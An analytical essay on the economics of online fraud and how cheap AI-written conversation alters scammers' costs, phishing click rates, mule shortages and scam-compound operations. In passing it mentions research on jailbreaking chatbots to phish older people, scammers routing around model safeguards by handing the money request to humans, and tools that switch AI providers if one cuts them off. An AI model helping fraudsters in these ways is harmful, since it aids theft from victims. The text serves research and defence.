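The evidence that fraudsters changed method to pursue a better opportunity is best documented for BEC. West African police told INTERPOL that fraudsters stole an average of $2.7 million a year from businesses between 2013 and 2015, against $422,000 from individuals. Trend Micro and INTERPOL suggest this difference as a possible reason for the growth of BEC, but they cite no testimony from offenders. Speed may also have mattered. MediaPost's *Study Finds* reports Agari's estimate that a BEC fraud pays off in under three days and a romance fraud in 25, though the romance frauds Whitty studied often took much longer. Lusthaus and colleagues had no direct evidence that the same groups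 moved from advance-fee fraud to BEC. Alpha did switch from defrauding individuals to defrauding companies, and sent his first known BEC email in November 2015, but this is a single case, documented by a company that sells protection against BEC.

Sextortion seems to have grown out of romance fraud. Operators had persuaded some of Whitty's interviewees in 2013 to undress on camera after their money ran out, and some were then blackmailed. Later fraudsters made blackmail their main business and skipped most of the courtship. An organisation that collects reports concerning children received 139 about sextortion in 2021, 10,731 in 2022 and 26,718 in 2023, according to an article by Lazarus and Button republished by the University of Portsmouth. Some of that rise may reflect greater awareness, and Lazarus and Button warn that clear crime statistics do not exist. Meta's *Combating Financial Sextortion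 Scams From Nigeria* (2024) names Yahoo Boys as the main force behind the trend. The quick payoff is a plausible motive, but none of the work cited here involved asking offenders why they changed.

### Quick changes and slow ones

Agari's files show roughly how long different changes take. When Alpha turned to BEC, he tried various templates and disguises and settled on one within a few months. In September 2016 the group stopped forging its targets' own email addresses and began using webmail accounts or domains it had registered itself. Agari gives no reason, though mail systems may have become better at rejecting forged addresses. The switch required only new accounts or domains.

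Building a supply of bank accounts took much longer, up to five years. Agari says the group began targeting companies once it had enough mules, most of them victims of the romance frauds Alpha had run since 2010. The supply may have been ready sooner, since Alpha may not have thought of business email compromise until then. One woman, whom Agari calls Jane, opened five accounts and bought twenty prepaid cards over 18 months for a boyfriend the group had invented. Her first passwords were declarations of love, and her last was about being worn out. She died in September 2017, and the next month a member of the group tried to take out a car loan in her name.

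The group recruited to meet the same need. Most of the 19 people who joined between 2015 and 2017 supplied mule accounts, and one of them, "Beta", passed on more than 150 in four years. Much of the writing, by contrast, came from a few shared documents.

Changing the payment method could reduce income even when the new request was easy to write. In July 2018 the group, like many others, began asking employees to buy gift cards instead of sending wire transfers. Over five months it received at least 132 cards and made $12,000 to $14,000 by selling them on a cryptocurrency exchange. That November it asked Agari's finance chief for a single wire transfer of $19,725. The group gave up gift cards the same month, as the price of bitcoin crashed. Agari notes the timing but doesn't claim that the crash was the cause.

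The group then turned to diverting executives' salaries onto prepaid debit cards. Agari's explanation is that a mule can order these cards online, with fewer checks than at a bank branch. A newer member, "Zeta", supplied more than 140 cards in 18 months, almost eight a month compared with Beta's three. The increase came from card companies' looser checks, which made accounts easier to get, and not from any improvement in the group's writing.

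Finding partners was also slow, because fraudsters cheat each other. The group Agari studied asked every victim for proof of payment, partly so that an operator could answer a mule broker who claimed the money had never arrived. In the London invoice network, a dispute over one valuable mule account ended only after someone visited the man who refused to give it up.

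## The costs and returns of a fraud campaign

A fraudster can send a copied script to a million people for almost nothing, but answering those who write back takes hours, and most of them will never send money. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, offers a simple model of this problem. It defines viable targets as people who would eventually pay. Someone who answers but never pays is a false positive and wastes the fraudster's effort.

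### Why an absurd story can pay

Suppose a fraudster writes to N people and a share d of them are viable. His opening message acts as a filter, because a share t of the viable people answer it and a share f of the others do. He gains G from each viable person who answers and loses C on each false positive. His profit is

N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

G is the net gain from a paying victim, after subtracting the launderer's cut and the cost of the time spent on that victim. Sending the opening message is free.

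A more believable message raises both t and f, but at different rates. The likeliest payers tend to answer even an outlandish story, so each step towards plausibility brings in more non-payers for every extra payer. If a small step raises t by dt and f by df, it adds N × d × G × dt to his income and N × (1 − d) × C × df to his costs. He should keep going until those amounts are equal, which happens when

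dt/df = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

When few people would pay, or conversations cost a lot compared with what a victim yields, a fraudster should keep a story that puts nearly everyone off. He loses many people who would have paid, because finding them would mean talking to far too many who would not.

When viable people are rarer, a fraudster does best by pursuing a smaller share of them. In one of Herley's examples, a fraudster is fairly good at spotting prospects and gains nine times what a failed conversation costs. If 1 person in 10 is viable, he does best by pursuing 82 per cent of the viable people. If 1 in 100 is viable, he should pursue only 34 per cent of them, so the number of his victims falls almost 24-fold when the number of viable people falls tenfold.

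Herley used the model to explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria, a country widely associated with scams, when their writers could claim to be from anywhere. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned some other West African country. Mentioning Nigeria puts off people who have seen such an email before or who ask a relative for advice, so the few who still answer are unusually good prospects.

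Herley's explanation assumes that people who answer an outlandish email pay more often than people who answer a plausible one, but he had no records of who replied and who paid. Many senders probably copied the outlandish story from a shared format rather than choosing it. It could still have survived for Herley's reason if the people who used it did well enough to pass it on.

flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post that shares his title, also disputes his description of the victims as gullible. It cites Ottenheimer, who analysed the language of these emails and said that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors and bankers. This is consistent with the model, which requires only that a strange story separates payers from non-payers, whatever their schooling.

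Fraudsters screen the people they talk to. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a chatbot that posed as a victim and, when Nigerian scammers used the codeword "alaye" early in a conversation, asked what it meant. The scammers use the word to recognise one another and avoid wasting time on a fellow fraudster.

### An invented campaign

In this invented example, a fraudster writes to 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 would pay him $2,000 each. Cash-out takes 40 per cent, the same split as in the London invoice fraud, which leaves him $1,200 per victim. The example ignores the small cost of talking to the people who pay. If he tells an outlandish story, 50 of the 100 answer, as do 0.1 per cent of the others. If he tells a believable one, 90 of the 100 answer, as do 5 per cent of the others.

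| Story | People who answer | Payers among them | Profit if a wasted conversation costs $20 | Profit if it costs $0.20 | Profit at $0.20 if mules can handle only 50 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlandish | about 1,050 | 50 | $40,000 | $59,800 | $59,800 |
| Believable | about 50,000 | 90 | loss of $892,000 | $98,000 | $50,000 |

At $20 a conversation, the fraudster loses heavily with the believable story. It brings 40 more payers but also about 49,000 more people who never pay, or roughly 1,225 for each extra payer, so he would spend $24,500 on conversations to earn $1,200. At 20 cents a conversation, he would spend $245 to earn the same amount, and the believable story becomes much the better choice. Switching to it is profitable once a wasted conversation costs less than about 98 cents. Some filter is still worth having at 20 cents, since he would lose about $80,000 if all one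 million people answered him.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023) made a similar prediction without a mathematical model in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that plenty of people answer scam emails, that the labour of persuading them limits scammers, and that language models would soon loosen this limit. If they are right, opening messages should become more ordinary and far more people should end up talking to fraudsters.

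There is some evidence that generative AI has increased scams that depend on a reply. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile scam messages using Reddit data, reports that these scams rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT and its rivals became widely available. Many of the messages are written as if sent to a wrong number, so a polite person might answer. The timing proves little, however, because scam compounds can also hold conversations cheaply by using captive workers, with or without software, and Reddit users may have become more willing to report the messages they received.

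A fraudster's time is harder to price than the table suggests, because it can be valued by the lawful wage or by the fraud income he gives up. A lawful job in Barragan's Lagos suburb might pay $18 a month, or roughly ten cents an hour, so by the first measure software would save very little money. But a Yahoo Boy can keep up only so many conversations. If his limit is fifty, every non-payer takes the place of someone who might have paid, and he should count that lost chance as a cost. A language model is then worth more to him for the extra conversations it lets him handle than for the wages it saves.

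### When accounts set the limit

The last column of the table shows the case where the fraudster's mules can handle only 50 payments. Cheaper conversations raise his profit from $40,000 to at most about $60,000, and all of the increase comes from spending less on them. He also has no reason to switch to the believable story, because 50 people already pay when he uses the outlandish one.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that bank fraud with stolen passwords follows this pattern. The US rule Regulation E limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it quickly, so banks allow only transfers they can reverse. A thief with a stolen password therefore needs a mule. In their example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 and forwards $8,100 by an irreversible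 method. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up $8,100 in debt.

They argued that criminals steal far more passwords than mules, the people who move the stolen money, can handle. One network of infected computers was collecting banking passwords at a rate of about 300,000 a year, while the journalist Brian Krebs, who had talked to more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer. Sellers asked at most about 5 per cent of an account's balance for its password, which implies that whoever could empty the account kept at least about 95 per cent. The security company Cisco claimed that stolen passwords might exceed the capacity of mules by 10,000 to one.

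Some of this evidence is weak. Cisco sells protection against such thefts, and the prices are only what sellers asked for, since no published account had recorded a completed sale. Florêncio and Herley also considered only American consumers' bank accounts. A romance victim makes the payment himself, so the bank has less duty to refund him and the fraudster has less need of a mule to make the payment final. The fraudster still needs an account that doesn't lead back to him. The shortage of mules is probably milder in these frauds, though Agari's group may still have taken years to build its supply.

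The invented campaign shows how a shortage of launderers could raise their prices. Finding one more payer costs the fraudster about $245 at the cheap rate, so he would gain by paying a launderer anything up to $1,755 to receive the next $2,000. If many fraudsters were in his position, competition among them could push the launderer's share from 40 per cent towards 88. Launderers would then get most of the benefit of cheap conversation, even though they never use a language model.

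If 90 people are ready to pay and the accounts can take only 50 payments, a warning campaign that saves 40 of those people leaves the number of victims unchanged. Closing some of the accounts reduces it immediately. In their earlier *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley similarly argued that a small fall in password thefts would not reduce fraud and that banks should make mules harder to recruit.

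### Many fraudsters, the same victims

The model assumes one fraudster with sole access to the victims, but in practice thousands of fraudsters write to the same people. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies the economics of fishing to phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. Phishers share a pool of money that refills slowly. As their total effort E increases, the total they steal, H(E), rises to a peak and then falls, because they take money faster than new trusting customers replace the old ones. A single owner of the pool would stop at or before the peak, but nobody owns it, so newcomers keep arriving until the total stolen only just covers the total cost, H(E) = a × E, where a is the cost of an hour of effort, including what the phisher could have earned elsewhere.

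If a new tool cuts the cost of an hour's work, its first users make a profit, but others copy them, total effort rises, and the pool shrinks further. On this view, a flood of phishing emails is a sign that phishers earn little. The two researchers estimated American losses from phishing at about $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of the figure in a widely quoted survey, and warned that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

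The decline in total takings that Herley and Florêncio describe depends on fraudsters' effort having passed the peak, the point beyond which more effort reduces the total stolen. To show that it had, they cited an estimate that 66 per cent of the population had already received phishing emails. Almost everyone with an email account has received a "Nigerian prince" email, but few have received daily messages from a romance fraudster for three months, because each such fraud took so much work. If labour costs kept romance fraudsters well short of the peak, lowering those costs should at first increase the total they steal, and the decline would come later, if at all.

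They also assume that each stolen dollar removes at least one dollar from the pool, because victims become more careful. But the London lottery network's lists of past victims, and the repeat frauds against Whitty's interviewees, suggest that one payment can make another more likely.

People who have never paid a fraudster do learn about frauds from news reports and from each other, and this cuts the profits of expensive frauds by a larger share than those of cheap ones. Suppose publicity halves the number of viable people in the invented campaign from 100 to 50. The fraudster with the outlandish story and $20 conversations sees his profit fall by three quarters, from $40,000 to $10,000. The fraudster with the believable story and 20-cent conversations sees his fall from $98,000 to $44,000, which is still more than the first earned before the publicity. Public wariness could therefore end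 many labour-intensive frauds that would survive if conversations cost less.

### How a fraud business grows

These limits matter at different points in the life of a fraud network. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and traces the growth of a crime through six stages. Some infrastructure has to make the crime possible. Newcomers must overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill, and then find a way to run the crime at a larger scale. Bottlenecks slow them down, and how far they get also depends on whether defenders are absent or ineffective. Growth stops when the crime is saturated, for example because too many groups compete for the same resources.

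Romance fraud fits the six stages fairly well. Dating sites made it possible, the barriers were English and a workable script, and its scale depended on how many hours each operator worked. Language models lower those barriers and let each operator do more in the same time, so networks that use them may sooner run short of accounts or of victims whom no other fraudster is targeting. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, applied the same stages to discussions of generative AI on underground forums. They found little disruption so far and some sign that saturation is holding back new schemes.

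Lack of money also limits growth. According to a post about the six-stage paper on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, criminals can't raise outside investment and must pay for anything new out of their profits, so a run of bad luck can ruin them. Herley considers a fraudster who finds one payer in every thousand conversations, each of which costs $20. If he starts with $10,000, he has a 60 per cent chance of spending it all before anyone pays. He can't tell whether he has been unlucky or has misjudged the business, so he has to stick to the surest prospects and ignore others who would have been profitable on average.

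At 20 cents a conversation, $10,000 buys 50,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim is close to zero. Cheaper conversations are therefore worth more to a small group without savings than the average profit suggests.

### What a single price leaves out

In a fraud that lasts months, the cost of a false positive depends on when the target drops out. Someone who loses interest after two days costs very little, while someone who backs out when asked for the money has used up the whole courtship. Automation makes the difference larger. In a study of romance-baiting described in Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), the researchers expect chatbots to do the long trust-building and a human to take over at the end to steer the victim to the fake investment, because asking for the money might trigger a language model's safeguards.

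Suppose the invented campaign works this way, and the human's part costs $20 for each person who reaches it. If one in twenty of the people who will never pay gets that far, the average false positive costs $1.20 instead of 20 cents. The believable story is more profitable only when a false positive costs less than 98 cents, so the fraudster should go back to the outlandish story, which now earns him about $59,000, compared with $48,000 for the believable one. A small amount of remaining human work can therefore undo most of the incentive to talk to everybody.

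Cheaper conversations also weaken a defence that Herley proposed, wasting fraudsters' time with decoys who look like good prospects. At $20 a conversation, 2,000 decoys would wipe out the $40,000 profit. At 20 cents, they would cost the fraudster $400. Researchers are now considering AI agents as decoys, as in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). These would do the most damage if they kept the conversation going until a human fraudster had to step in.

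In the model, each person is also either viable or not before the conversation starts. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar argues that language models make elaborate cons cheaper, so people who feel safe because they would never believe a Nigerian prince should expect better attempts. Herley's paper already covers part of this, since viability there depends on the particular fraud. He imagines 10,000 frauds, each of which would work on one person in 10,000. Everyone is then vulnerable to one of them, yet in his example the most profitable strategy reaches fewer than 1 per cent of people, because the fraudster can't tell cheaply who would fall for which fraud. Software that tried several stories on each person, or worked out from a few replies which one suited them, would weaken that protection.

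Victims differ greatly in how much they can pay. Herley and Florêncio examined a 2007 survey in which phishing victims reported a mean loss of $886 but a median of $200, and suspected that a few people had exaggerated. In romance fraud, a gap between the mean and the median is probably genuine, because losses varied widely among Whitty's interviewees.

Suppose that 99 of the 100 viable people in the invented campaign would pay $1,000 and one would pay $101,000, so the average is still $2,000. The outlandish story has an even chance of reaching the rich victim, and the fraudster makes $70,000 if that person answers and $10,000 if not. The believable story reaches that person nine times out of ten. Even if the fraudster's accounts can take only 50 payments, the believable story lets him collect from the 50 richest people who answered and make about $80,000 on average, well above the $60,000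 ceiling that applies when every victim pays the same. He would also need a launderer who could receive $101,000 from one person without alarming the bank.

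## Finding targets and making first contact

Copying a message to a million people costs almost nothing, but a fraudster also needs addresses, accounts to send from and someone to read the replies. The invented campaign left out these costs.

### Lists and profiles

Addresses were cheap long before language models. One man in the London invoice network had more than 1.5 million, and the lottery network bought lists of people who had already paid a fraudster. Researching the person behind an address took far more labour. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured this for spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one recipient, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. When they did the job by hand for four people, they spent an average of 23 minutes on research and 10 minutes on writing per person. Their software, built on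 language models, searched the web and wrote the email for about four cents. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88 per cent of participants and described the wrong person for 4 per cent. However, the participants had told the researchers their university and field of study, which made them easier to find than strangers.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, started with only email addresses. They found public information about 4,010 of 7,741 employees of a German university, so nearly half could only receive a generic email. For the others, research and writing cost about three cents per person.

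A tailored email needs very little information. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had models write emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, and found that 10 to 15 posts per person supplied nearly everything useful. The emails typically contained only one or two real details about the person, and the model made up the rest. The researchers did not send the emails, so they did not measure how many people would have clicked.

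How much money the software saves depends on whose time it replaces. At the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use, 34 minutes of work costs nearly $20. At the ten cents an hour that a lawful job might pay in Barragan's Lagos suburb, it costs about six cents. Czybik and colleagues needed only seven minutes per person by hand, which would cost about one cent at the Lagos wage, less than their software cost. The software would mainly help a Yahoo Boy produce more emails. He could write about 70 in an eight-hour day at seven minutes each, while the software produced about 80 an hour on a single graphics processor. Even 70 a day assumes he could work as fast as the person who did the job in seven minutes, a senior researcher who specialises in phishing.

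### Experiments on the opening message

Three experiments since 2024 have measured how many people click on AI-written emails.

| Experiment | Recipients | Email | Clicked (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people recruited around universities | Ordinary spam | 12 |
| | | One email by experts for their whole group | 54 |
| | | AI, tailored to each person | 54 |
| | | AI, tailored, then checked by a person | 56 |
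| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | AI, generic | 11 of people, 4.5 of emails |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | Human, generic | 4.1 |
| | | AI, generic | 3.7 |
| | | AI, tailored | 10.0 |
| | | Human, tailored | 24.2 |

The people in the 2024 experiment had signed up for a $5 gift card and expected marketing emails, which helps explain why more than half clicked. The software and the experts got similar click rates, but the experts wrote a single invitation to apply for research work, while the software tailored every email. Each group had only about 25 people, so the standard error was about 12 percentage points and a sizeable difference could have gone unnoticed. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

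In 2025 Reuters journalists worked with Heiding to test phishing emails on older Americans. The reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to succeed (Reuters, republished by Carrier Management, 2025). *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of the 108 volunteers clicked, or 11 per cent. Reuters compared this with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients found that 5.8 per cent of the test emails they sent to staff succeeded. The comparison is misleading because the first figure is a share of people, each of whom received up to three emails, while the second is a share of emails. Twelve clicks from 268 emails is 4.5 per cent, slightly below the workplace figure. The volunteers received no human-written emails, so the test shows that chatbots can deceive some older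 people, but not whether they do it better than earlier fraudsters did.

Czybik and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether AI writes more effective phishing emails, because they emailed thousands of people and compared human and AI writing directly. They sent the emails as part of a university's phishing training, a week after warning staff that a test was coming. The generic AI email did no better than the generic human one.

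Tailored AI emails drew 2.7 times as many clicks as generic AI emails, but part of that gap comes from who received them. Only people with public information could get a tailored email, and they were also more likely to click on a generic one. Of about 300 such people who received the generic AI email, roughly 7 per cent clicked, compared with roughly 5 per cent of another 300 who received the generic human-written email. Among comparable people, personal detail made the click rate about 1.5 to 2 times as high.

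Tailoring the emails made almost no difference for people with the most public information, of whom 6.3 per cent clicked on a tailored email and between 5 and 6 per cent on a generic one. The researchers think the models paraphrased long profiles until the specific details disappeared. Their own handwritten emails did much better with the same information, though they sent only 100. The models were fairly small and ran on the researchers' own hardware, so a stronger commercial model would probably close some of the gap.

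In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make phishing emails more convincing. They asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs, had a language model use those facts to write phishing emails, and asked the workers to rate how convincing the emails were. Each extra level of detail, from the workplace up to a named colleague and a shared project, added only 2.4 points out of 100. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake, so their ratings are weaker evidence than clicks, but they suggest that a detail has to fit the person's work to be useful.

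### Why better prose changes less than it seems

Fraudsters could already copy formats for free, and the London invoice fraudster seems to have done well despite his poor English. Clumsy writing may even help some frauds by putting off people who would never pay.

Many senders have adopted the tools anyway. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere estimate that by April 2025 language models wrote at least 51 per cent of the spam in their data, but only about 14 per cent of the business email compromise (BEC) messages. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, "rather than altering attack strategies".

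Heiding and colleagues made a much larger claim in 2024, that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 0.6 to 7.9 per cent of clicks lead to one, a range borrowed from lawful online marketing. At the middle rate of 2.35 per cent, a fraudster whose time is worth the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour would lose $2 an hour with the experts' email and make a profit of $95 an hour with the automated ones. They estimated that the software would cost $16,120 to build, which he would recover after writing to 10,213 people.

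Most of that profit depends on more than half the recipients clicking. If 10 per cent click, as in the German experiment, and everything else stays the same, he has to write to about 90,000 people to recover his costs. At the lowest conversion rate, he loses money on every email. Building the software has probably become cheaper since 2024, but the estimate leaves out the launderer's share and, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge, the time needed to turn a click into money. Romance and advance-fee frauds depend on replies rather than clicks, and none of these experiments measured replies.

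### New languages

Language models may matter more in countries whose language fraudsters do not speak. Proofpoint analysed 240 million scam emails from May 2025 and found that 81.4 per cent targeted Japanese speakers, according to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025). The company credited generative AI with breaking the language barrier. But The Sun Malaysia (2025) adds that the surge began around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, and that most scams aimed at Japan used a Chinese-language crime tool. The tool was probably CoGUI, a ready-made phishing kit that Greig, in *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, links to Chinese-speaking criminals. Proofpoint also sells email protection, so its executive's comment to Computer Weekly about a "huge spike" in non-English markets is not independent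 evidence.

Translating the opening message was never a large cost, because one competent translation can serve millions of copies of the same email. Answering a victim in Japanese every day for two months was expensive, because the operator needed the language throughout. The evidence that scammers use AI in these conversations comes from South-East Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds. All 34 who were asked about AI, from late 2024 onwards, said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers routinely used it to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.

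Most Nigerian and Ghanaian fraudsters already write English, so translation would let them reach speakers of other languages, whom fewer fraudsters have approached. They would still need someone in the new country to receive bank transfers, unless victims paid in cryptocurrency or gift cards.

### Sending in bulk

Email needs no postage, but mail providers track which senders attract complaints and block or hide their messages. Fraudsters therefore have to keep replacing their domains, the internet addresses they send from. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this costs about one cent per email. For the invented campaign, that would be $10,000, and tailoring every email at four cents would add $40,000. Together, these costs would take about half of the $98,000 that the believable story earned. Tailoring would be worth the money if it doubled the number of payers, but not if it mainly attracted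 people who would never pay.

In the German experiment, the university set its spam filter to let the emails through. When the researchers tested 3,949 of their emails against the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. They note that the repeated sender names would have exposed the campaign, so defenders may do better to look at who is sending emails than at how well they are written.

Romance fraud and romance-baiting often begin on dating sites and messaging apps. Fraudsters need an account there, and usually a phone number to open it. Nigeria requires people to link their SIM cards to a national identity number, which makes a local number risky to use for fraud. Fraudsters can buy other people's identities instead. Gressel and colleagues report that compounds pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents used to set up a profile. Suppose an account costs $85 and a fraudster can use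 it to message 1,000 strangers before the platform closes it. Each contact then costs 8.5 cents, far more than the text of the message. A million contacts would require 1,000 accounts costing $85,000, leaving $13,000 of the $98,000. If the platform closed accounts after 500 contacts, the campaign would lose money. An attractive dating profile avoids some of this expense because interested people message the fraudster first.

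The software sold to compounds suggests that getting and keeping accounts is a constant problem for them. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a C4ADS report on these tools, lists 13 products that a company called 007TG recommended to its customers. Two sold temporary phone numbers, and one sold internet connections that hide where a user is. Another offered to "nurture" accounts and to recover data from banned ones. Platforms tend to restrict new accounts most tightly, so an account with a long, ordinary history is worth more to a fraudster. A language model can fill a new account with plausible posts, but it cannot make the account older. 007TG shut down in December 2025, saying that hackers had broken into its servers.

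### Sorting the replies

The believable story brought about 50,000 replies. If an operator spent ten minutes on each to decide whether to continue, sorting them would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Sorting the outlandish story's 1,050 replies would take about a month. Software can save more labour in sorting replies than in any other step of first contact.

Gressel and colleagues describe how compounds screen targets by hand. In the first few conversations, workers find out a target's name, age, job, city, family, hobbies, daily routine and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. A language model could ask the same questions and record the answers. The tools that Di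 Girolamo examined already let managers tag targets and pass them from one scammer to another, but fully automatic conversation was rare. AI-written greetings and having each worker run several AI-assisted chats at once were still being tested, and insiders said that trafficked workers cost less than access to a model. Yahoo Boys have no captive staff, so they have more reason to automate this step.

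An operator can learn from a target's early answers whether they have savings or are lonely, but may find out only after weeks of conversation whether they will call a relative before sending money.

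## Building trust by text: chatbots compared with human operators

Most of the labour in romance-baiting goes into the weeks of friendly conversation between a target's first reply and the request for money. The best evidence on whether software can take over this work comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed former workers from South-East Asian scam compounds and then tested a chatbot against human operators. Many compound workers are captives, so any comparison of labour and software costs has to allow for that.

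### Who does the talking in a compound

Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers reached them through charities, survivors' networks and contacts in the field, and took notes instead of recording. Survivors can describe their own working day well, but few would have seen a syndicate's accounts, so their testimony is stronger on how the work was organised than on what it cost.

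Gressel and colleagues divide a romance-baiting fraud into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, scammers make first contact and ask early questions to weed out unpromising targets. In the Line, they build trust. In the Sinker, senior staff introduce the victim to a fake investment platform, let them withdraw a small profit, press them for larger sums and launder the proceeds.

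In the Myanmar division, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 40 or so included managers, launderers and technicians as well as the people who asked victims for money, who were therefore very few. These figures come from a single division, but 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers between staff.

The handovers do not always go to a specialist. Hansen (2026), in *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia’s scam centers*, describes Akshit, a former bank and call-centre worker from India whom a recruiter sold to a Cambodian compound in 2024. A "developer" there wrote to many people and passed anyone who responded to a "chatter", who spent three or four days finding out whether love or profit interested them more. A "killer" then told them how to transfer the money. Victims typically started with about $250 and lost a few thousand dollars in all. Akshit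 worked in all three roles. Perhaps his compound could do without specialists because a bungled demand cost it a few thousand dollars, whereas the victims in Gressel and colleagues' account often lost tens or hundreds of thousands.

The conversations follow scripts closely. One Malaysian survivor recalled copying and pasting prepared dialogue after training that covered personality types. Another played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask about the details of her work. This persona protects an operator who would struggle with technical questions.

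Operators who used ChatGPT every day translated with it, pasted in victims' messages to get draft replies, and had it rewrite their own drafts in the style of, for example, an upper-class professional. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A person still chose what to send, and nobody described a chatbot that handled all of the trust-building.

These tools also make human operators cheaper. One insider who spoke no English used ChatGPT to work in the language, and Di Girolamo notes in the C4ADS report that compounds can now recruit people whatever languages they speak. Managers therefore no longer have to find English speakers like Akshit. By lowering the cost of human labour, cheaper translation may slow the replacement of workers by chatbots for a while.

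### Software that connects the workers

The software used in scam compounds that Di Girolamo and the Associated Press examined resembles the programs ordinary sales teams use to track customers, and its suppliers advertised it to Chinese companies wanting to sell abroad. The product that can answer messages automatically also puts a worker's conversations on one screen, and its designers wanted it to show whether a colleague had already approached a target.

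Another product records every chat and can translate it into Chinese, so a supervisor can follow a conversation in a language that neither the supervisor nor the worker speaks. Some of the software takes random screenshots of workers' desktops and tracks the mood of a target's replies, which would help managers judge how well a worker is doing. One monitoring product could draw on more than 20 AI models and suppliers, so its users could switch to another if one company cut them off.

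Scammers confirmed that they used these tools, but most of the detail about features comes from advertisements, program code and a 2024 job posting for a programmer. These sources don't show how often compounds turned on the automatic replies. A compound that already keeps its conversations in one system is well prepared for automation, because a chatbot could read the same records and pass victims to the same senior staff. The built-in chatbots answered in Chinese by default, so the suppliers probably weren't trying to sell to Yahoo Boys. A Yahoo Boy can get similar help with his messages from an ordinary chatbot, but without the shared records.

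### A week of texting with a person and a program

In early 2025 Gressel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could do the trust-building stage alone. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The program kept notes on earlier days and replied at roughly the pace of someone texting. The volunteers did not know that one partner was a program.

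Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the fourth day the chatbot claimed to be ill to win sympathy. On the seventh day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The 22 people who finished the week trusted the chatbot more than the person. Wired reports average scores of 3.78 for the chatbot and 3.31 for the person on a five-point scale, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). Most of the difference came from emotional trust and a sense of connection. The gap in reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise, was not statistically significant. Participants sent the chatbot between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

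Forty-six per cent of participants installed the chatbot's app and 18 per cent installed the person's, which works out at ten people and four. This result is less secure than the one on trust. Every participant received both requests, so a proper test depends on the people who granted only one. If all four who installed the person's app also installed the chatbot's, a gap this big would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If only three of them did, the figure is 7 per cent, and if none did, 18 per cent.

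The requests also differed, as the person recommended a puzzle game and the chatbot recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. It had mentioned this work two days earlier. Many people would rather try something a friend has worked on than download a game. The researchers used different apps because two identical requests would have looked suspicious, but they therefore cannot separate the effect of the persuader from the effect of the request.

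The human partners came from the lead author's university and were not fraudsters. They had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their normal work. An experienced operator might have closed some of the gap with the chatbot. But a compound worker with dozens of chats open on a 15-hour shift may give each target less attention than these partners did. The chatbot's main advantage seems to have been that it could always reply attentively, and this advantage should grow with the number of conversations a human operator has to handle.

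The experiment put no money at stake, and the volunteers had little reason to be wary because both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. They also had to keep chatting every day, whereas most real targets can stop replying whenever they like. Ten of the 32 people who started withdrew, for lack of time or interest according to the researchers, and the results exclude them. The experiment is therefore much more informative about how much people come to like a partner they keep talking to than about how many targets a chatbot would lose.

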